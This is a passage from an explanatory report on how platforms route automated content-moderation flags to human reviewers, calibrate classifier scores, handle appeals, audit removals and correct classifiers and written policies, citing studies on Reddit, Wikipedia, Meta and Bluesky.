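### Which reviewers benefited, and how

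The table sorts the aids by the benefit that the experiments support.

| Benefit | Aid | Who reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster work | Structured explanations | 25 professional moderators |
| Better correction of wrong flags | None clearly; neutral context had mixed results | Crowd workers |
| Less distress | Highlighted words | Crowd workers |
| Stated preference, without a measured gain in mood or fatigue | Milder wording | Volunteers with an average age of 24, few of whom had moderated |

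Giving people reasons for both verdicts doesn't fit any row in the table, because it mainly prevented a harm that one-sided reasons had caused. The experiment with platform users found that AI-labelled suggestions changed which side people supported, but it didn't test whether those changes corrected mistakes.

Only the Snapchat experiment used professional moderators. Some volunteers in the experiment on altered text came from the researchers' university, and just 11 of the 80 volunteers had moderation experience.

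Using crowd workers in place of moderators could bias the results in either direction. Crowd workers don't know a platform's detailed rules, so they may be easier to persuade than a moderator who has learned, for example, the exception for reclaimed slurs. But they also have no quota and little reason to hurry, so a fresh crowd worker may question a plausible explanation that a moderator near the end of a shift would accept.

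## Deciding which cases moderators see and making corrections last

In the experiments with reviewers, researchers chose which flags people saw. A platform has to make that choice itself because it can't pay people to read everything. The choice matters because moderators can't correct wrong flags they never see. After a moderator corrects a flag, the platform still has to prevent the same mistake from affecting other users.

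### A rule for sending cases to a person

Let p be the chance that an item breaks the rule. Suppose that removing a permitted item costs 4, leaving up a violation costs 6, and paying a person to review the item costs 1. The units don't matter, only the ratios. If the reviewer is never wrong, the platform's three options have these expected costs:

leave the item up: 6p

remove it: 4 × (1 − p)

send it to a reviewer: 1

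Review has a lower expected loss than leaving the item up when 6p is more than 1, or p is above 0.17. It has a lower expected loss than removal when 4 × (1 − p) is more than 1, or p is below 0.75. The platform should therefore leave up items with p below 0.17, remove those above 0.75, and pass the rest from the machine to a person, which is called deferral.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If this one gets 10% of cases wrong, whatever the item, a review costs

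1 + 0.1 × [6p + 4 × (1 − p)] = 1.4 + 0.2p

and the band narrows to about 0.24–0.62. With these costs, a reviewer who errs more than about 29% of the time isn't worth asking at all. More time per case should reduce the errors, but it also makes each review more expensive, so it could widen the band or narrow it.

The woman's post about her own ethnic group scored 0.83. If that is the true probability, this rule removes her post unread, because the expected loss from a wrongful removal is only 4 × 0.17 = 0.68. If the decision would also disable her account, and the platform counts a wrongful disablement as 100 instead of 4, the upper limit rises to 0.99 with a perfect reviewer. A person should then review both her case and the car-seat seller's (0.97). Platforms therefore have a good reason to set a separate threshold for each penalty.

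Choosing which costs to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. A platform that counts its own wage bill but not the seller's lost income will greatly underestimate the cost of a wrongful removal.

### Calibration and confident mistakes

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of items scored at 0.9 violate the platform's policy. A classifier's raw scores often aren't calibrated. A platform can check by having people judge a random sample of items at each score level without seeing the scores. If only 120 of 200 items scored at 0.9 violate the policy, the platform should treat that score as p = 0.6, which moves those items from automatic removal to review.

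A score can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for a small group of posts. Suppose 1,000 posts score 0.9 and 900 of them break the rule, which matches the score. Fifty of these posts contain a reclaimed slur, and 40 of those 50 are permitted. The true probability that a post in this group breaks the rule is 0.2, but the platform removes all 50 without a moderator reading them.

The deferral rule misses mistakes made with high confidence because it sends reviewers the posts on which the software's confidence is low. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, three in 100 removals at a score of 0.97 are wrong, or 30,000 in a million. To reach the people whose posts are wrongly removed, the platform needs a route to review that doesn't depend on the score, such as an appeal, a random audit, or a standing instruction that a person must read certain kinds of post.

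### Sending uncertain comments to a moderator

Platforms have often sent moderators the comments with the highest scores. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared this with sending the comments whose scores were closest to 0.5. Their models were versions of BERT, which is much smaller than the language models platforms use today, so the accuracy figures are outdated, but the comparison between the two queues is still useful.

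The team trained the models on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then also tried them on comments from about 50 news sites. No moderators took part. The simulation assumed a person who was always right but could read only a fixed share of the comments, from 0.1% to 20%. Under that assumption,

accuracy with review = model's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments that the model got wrong

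If a model is right about 92% of all comments, and moderators review a queue of 10% of them in which the model is wrong 40% of the time, correcting every mistake in the queue would raise accuracy by 4 points, to 96%. A moderator who errs on one comment in ten would add only 3 points, because she would miss some of the model's mistakes and reverse some of its correct decisions.

When moderators reviewed the comments the model was uncertain about, the share of reviewed comments that it had misclassified rose by more than 30 percentage points. When they could read a larger share of all comments, however, the high-score queue overtook the uncertain queue on this measure. The models raised false alarms at a higher rate than they missed violations, and a moderator who reads far enough down a list of high scores will find many of those false alarms. The overall results still favoured the uncertain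 queue, but a platform that worries mainly about wrongful removals has some reason to review high-scoring comments as well, since they include the model's confident mistakes.

The models did much worse on the news sites. For the basic model, the chance that a toxic comment would score higher than a harmless one fell from about 97% to 78% (guessing would give 50%). Its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, but approving every comment would have been 97.5% accurate because only 2.5% were toxic. The models' uncertainty estimates also became worse at identifying likely mistakes. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a model can learn to associate certain words with toxicity and then misjudge reclaimed slurs and replies that reject an insult, with high confidence. A training method meant to help with such problems made the uncertainty estimates worse.

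Part of a model's uncertainty comes from gaps in its training, such as unfamiliar new slang, and a moderator who knows the slang can help. The rest comes from comments that people disagree about. A moderator can make a decision on one of these comments, but another moderator might have made the opposite one.

Newer language models raise a similar difficulty when they return only a verdict, because the platform has no score to calibrate. The platform could run two models and send their disagreements to a person, but this would miss cases where both models make the same mistake. People may also disagree about the right answer, as they did about crude posts in the Bluesky study.

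### Deciding in advance when the model may act

A moderator may know which posts the software handles badly even when the scores don't show it. With conditional delegation, she writes rules for when the model may act alone. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested a version in which the rules are keywords. The system reports a comment if it contains a keyword and the model predicts it is toxic.

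This can catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence, since a moderator can leave a reclaimed slur off the list. One of the model's false alarms was a comment from a Pakistani Reddit user who described getting banned for using a slur for Pakistanis. A score threshold would have let the system act on that comment if the model's confidence was high enough, while a careful list of keywords might have prevented that. In the experiment, the system ignored comments outside the rules, but a platform could send them to a person.

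The 240 participants were crowd workers who each searched through comments and wrote at least ten rules. Most could see the model's predictions, while a comparison group wrote plain keyword rules that report every comment containing a given word. Half the participants worked on Wikipedia comments similar to the model's training data, and half on Reddit comments that differed from that data.

On the Wikipedia comments, delegation had higher precision than either the model alone or plain keywords. On Reddit, it improved on the model but did no better than plain keywords. The model performed poorly there, with 58% precision even when it acted only on scores above 0.93. If a model is that bad on a community's own posts, moderators may as well use a keyword list, which is easier to understand.

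Some participants also saw the words the model relied on most. This helped them write rules faster, but on Reddit their rules as a set had lower precision than plain keywords. Many participants adopted one of the listed words, a common swear word that Reddit users also put in harmless comments. As in the experiments with reviewers, explaining the model's reasoning passed on some of its faults.

Lai and colleagues tested precision and coverage, not recall, so the results don't show how many violations the rules missed. They also tried a version of the model on a live subreddit, but the moderators asked them to switch it off because it raised so many false alarms.

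### What volunteers want to control

AutoModerator runs rules that each subreddit's moderators write. A volunteer created the program before Reddit adopted it, according to *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023). Mistakes are easier to correct because moderators can trace a wrong removal to a particular line and change it. But the rules can't distinguish a quoted insult from a real one. Interviews with 16 moderators, summarised by Lai and colleagues, showed that AutoModerator made the work more efficient but also created new work, and that moderators lacked a way to monitor how well their keyword rules performed.

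A tool called ModSandbox covers part of that gap. According to *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025), it helps moderators see what a rule would do and improve it. For example, a moderator about to ban a word could notice that half the matching posts are harmless before the rule removes any of them.

*Crossmod* (2019) describes a system that learns from moderators' decisions instead of relying on them to write rules. Its designers interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits, then trained a group of classifiers on many past moderation decisions from different communities. They tested the system on simulated live conversations from two large subreddits, so the results can't show how moderators would handle its mistakes in daily use. The system also predates current language models.

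A subreddit can use a classifier trained on other communities' moderation decisions without having thousands of its own, but the classifier also brings in those communities' standards. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) points out that two subreddits can both have the rule "Be civil" and disagree about what breaks it. A moderator might reasonably prefer a clumsy rule that she wrote herself. Atreja and colleagues note that moderators have resisted replacing rules with machine learning, partly because they find the newer systems hard to understand and control, even when those systems perform better.

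### Asking users for more before a moderator reads an appeal

On r/pics, a subreddit with 29 million members, a banned user could appeal with a single sentence. The moderator then had to look through the user's history, ask questions and wait for answers. Atreja and colleagues worked with the moderators to build AppealMod, a bot that hides each appeal until the user has filled in a form. The form asks users what reason they were given for the ban, what happened, what they would do differently, and which rule they broke, in their own words. It also shows them five comments and asks which ones the subreddit should allow.

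The bot gives the answers to the moderators, who make every decision themselves, as they had insisted. One worried that a fully automatic system would reject a banned user who sincerely asked what was wrong with a slur, because the question would contain the slur.

For four months in 2022, the team randomly assigned 880 users who appealed a permanent ban to the usual process or to the form.

| | Usual process | With the form |
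|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read but granted nearly as many. They answered 80% of the appeals they saw, up from 60%, and said the forms gave them context they couldn't get from a user's history. Completing the form took about five minutes and made a reply more likely.

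The other 311 users abandoned their appeals. Atreja and colleagues conclude that these users were insincere or abusive, but their data don't establish this. A classifier labelled only 52 of the 311 abandoned appeals as toxic. The evidence on sincerity is that users were more likely to finish the form if their first message resembled appeals that moderators had granted. But moderators favoured people who apologised, so this resemblance partly measures remorse.

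That is a problem for anyone banned by mistake. The form asks users which rule they broke and how they would behave differently. The woman who used a slur about herself would have to either express regret for something she was allowed to do or dispute the question's premise. A separate option, "I didn't break this rule, because…", would suit her better. The form was also only in English, which the researchers acknowledge may have made it harder for people who speak English as a second language.

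The form may have reduced successful appeals, even though their numbers were similar with and without it. The success rate was 11.0% without the form and 9.5% with it, but with so few successes, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 5.5-point drop to a 2.5-point rise. A 5.5-point drop would mean losing half of all successful appeals. Moderators never saw the abandoned appeals, so nobody knows how many of those bans were wrong. Reading a random sample of the 311 would have been an easy way to find out.

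### The Colombian police cartoon

A successful appeal normally restores one post but can leave the cause of the removal in place, as the Oversight Board's Colombian police cartoon decision (2022) shows. Meta had wrongly added a cartoon that criticised police violence to a bank of banned images, and its matching software then removed the cartoon wherever it found it. Of the 215 appeals against these removals, 98% succeeded, but Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the case had reached the Board.

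If the platform had counted reversals for each bank entry, it would have found the problem after the first dozen appeals. To do this, a platform has to record which entry, rule or model version caused each removal. It can then set a limit, say eight reversals in the first ten appeals, at which it stops using the entry to remove posts automatically until someone has checked it. The Board similarly recommended that Meta reassess banked images that attract many appeals, many of them successful.

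Where the correction has to go depends on what went wrong.

| Cause of the wrong removal | Lasting correction | Posts it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in an image bank | Withdraw the entry | Every copy of the image |
| Keyword rule that is too broad | Edit the rule | Every post that the rule catches |
| Mistaken pattern in a trained classifier | Relabel examples and retrain | Similar posts, but unpredictably |
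| Missing exception in a written policy | Add the exception | Later posts, if the model follows it |
| Missing context about one user | Restore the post and record the context | That post, and perhaps the user's later ones |

The first four corrections change only future decisions unless the platform also reviews past ones. It would have to find the posts that the faulty entry or rule removed, restore those that are permitted, and cancel any penalties that followed. Penalties are easy to forget, as when Discord users stayed banned after being cleared.

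### Looking again at similar cases

Restoring an image normally justifies restoring exact copies of it, although a caption can change what the image means. Posts that are merely similar need more care. In their Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues used software to find 1,000 unlabelled posts closest in meaning to posts that Bluesky had labelled. They judged only about 35% of these to be violations, so copying the labels across would have been wrong nearly two times out of three.

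That test used known violations to identify other possible violations. Restoring removed posts because they resemble one already restored might work better or worse, but the result is a reason not to do it automatically. Similarity is better for choosing which posts a moderator should reread than for deciding whether to restore them. The moderator could start with posts that the same classifier removed for the same reason, since those are more likely to share the cause of the mistake.

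### Retraining on moderators' decisions

Platforms can also feed corrections back into the classifier. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, simulated this with a method that lawyers use to search large collections of documents. A simple classifier started with one violation and one permitted comment. It then repeatedly chose 100 or 200 comments for review and learned from the answers, up to a total of about 8,000 comments. The method cut the review costs of finding 80% of the violations by 20% to 55%.

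These classifiers are also outdated, and the simulation took every answer from an existing dataset, so it didn't account for reviewers getting tired or rushed. On a real platform, their wrong answers would go into the training data. Mercari took this risk when it trained its models on past deletions. The simulation focused on finding violations, so it doesn't show whether retraining prevents wrongful removals.

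A single restored post has little effect among thousands of training examples. The platform could give corrected cases extra weight, but it also needs to know why the moderator restored them. If she restored the car-seat listing because the model number differed from the recalled one, the classifier should learn from it. But if she restored a post because the user's profile showed membership in the group mentioned, the same words from someone outside the group might still break the rule. A classifier trained only on text would wrongly learn to allow them from anyone.

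Moderators' corrections may be more useful for testing a classifier than for training it. Before switching to a new version, the platform can run it on every post that moderators have restored and count how many it would remove again. If the platform keeps these posts permanently, it can also check whether a fix for one problem has brought back an older one.

### Random audits of cases nobody contested

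If a platform retrains its classifier only on items that the deferral rule sends to reviewers, the training data leaves out the mistakes the classifier made with high confidence. Appeals catch some of these mistakes but miss most. A random audit can find mistakes that appeals miss if it covers the whole range of classifier scores, including posts that nobody flagged, and if the auditors can't see the original decision.

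Suppose a platform removes a million posts, and auditors check 400 of them and find 40 mistakes. The error rate is about 10%, give or take roughly three percentage points. So far the audit has helped only 40 of the estimated 100,000 people whose posts were wrongly removed. But if 12 of the 40 mistakes came from one faulty rule, that rule has probably caused about 30,000 wrongful removals, and fixing it would do far more good than restoring the 40 posts.

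A small audit will miss rare causes. If one image bank entry caused 200 of the million removals, a sample of 400 would include any of them less than one time in ten. An audit of this size could easily have missed the Colombian cartoon, although a count of successful appeals would have exposed it. An error that affects thousands of people who never appeal would show up only in the audit. Platforms therefore need both audits and appeal counts, and should take extra samples of account bans and other severe penalties because these are much rarer.

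### Correcting the written policy

When a language model works from a written policy, moderators can correct the policy as well as individual decisions. If the model keeps flagging people who use a slur about themselves, a moderator can add a sentence allowing it, which applies from the next post onwards. She can also add the restored post to the prompt as an example. Majumdar and colleagues compared these two kinds of guidance on Bluesky posts.

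The full written policy was about 3,000 words. The other version replaced it with ten past decisions for each label and ten permitted posts. The table shows results on 1,000 random posts, using the examples that worked best, which were the most typical ones for each label.

| Model | Written policy: precision | Written policy: recall | Examples: precision | Examples: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
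| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Compared with the written policy, examples led Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 to catch more violations but also to flag more permitted posts by mistake. The choice made little difference for Gemini 3.5. The sample contained so few violations that small differences are not meaningful, and even the larger changes in recall reflect only a handful of posts. Using examples was also much slower and more expensive. Gemma 4 handled about 10 posts a minute with examples and about 49 with the written policy, while GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much to run with examples.

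The examples most similar to the post under review worked worst. This counts against the obvious way to spread a correction, which is to show the model the most similar earlier decision. One possible reason is that the similar examples were all posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations. The permitted examples came from a separate collection, so they didn't include a near-identical post that was allowed. Pairs of similar posts with opposite verdicts might work better, but the study didn't test them.

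Moderators can use the models' stated reasons to find which passage of the rules to edit. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed over crude posts, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen 3.5 more often cited an exception. Adding a sentence on when the exception applies might settle many such cases at once. But a model's stated reason isn't necessarily what produced its verdict. Gemma 4 also never cited half of the 177 rules when explaining its decisions on the posts Bluesky had labelled. Those rules may not have been relevant to the posts, or Gemma 4 may tend to overlook them, in which case editing them would change nothing.

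Some models are also harder to steer than others. Llama Guard, a model specially trained to detect unsafe content, wrongly flagged 15% of 1,000 posts from verified organisations when it used its own categories. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, it still flagged 4%. Gemini 3.5, Gemma 4, GPT-5.6 and Qwen 3.5 flagged none of these posts with the full policy. However, posts from news outlets and universities are an easy test.

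The study didn't test what happens when someone edits one sentence of the policy after a mistake, and Majumdar and colleagues list the effect of policy changes as an open question. An exception for reclaimed slurs might let through abuse from people who falsely claim to be in the group. The models saw each post without the conversation around it or the pages it linked to, so no policy wording could have supplied the context that some decisions need. The researchers also didn't check whether the models treated some groups of users worse than others.

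A written policy may also leave out much of what moderators do. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers had to use those of its outside classification service for the details. On Reddit, stated rules rarely capture all the criteria moderators apply, according to *Decoding the Rule Book*. A moderator who restores a post may know that it was fine without being able to write down why, and her first attempt at a new sentence for the policy could easily be wrong. If she ran the edited policy on the collection of restored posts and a set of confirmed violations, she would see which other decisions the sentence changes before any user is affected.
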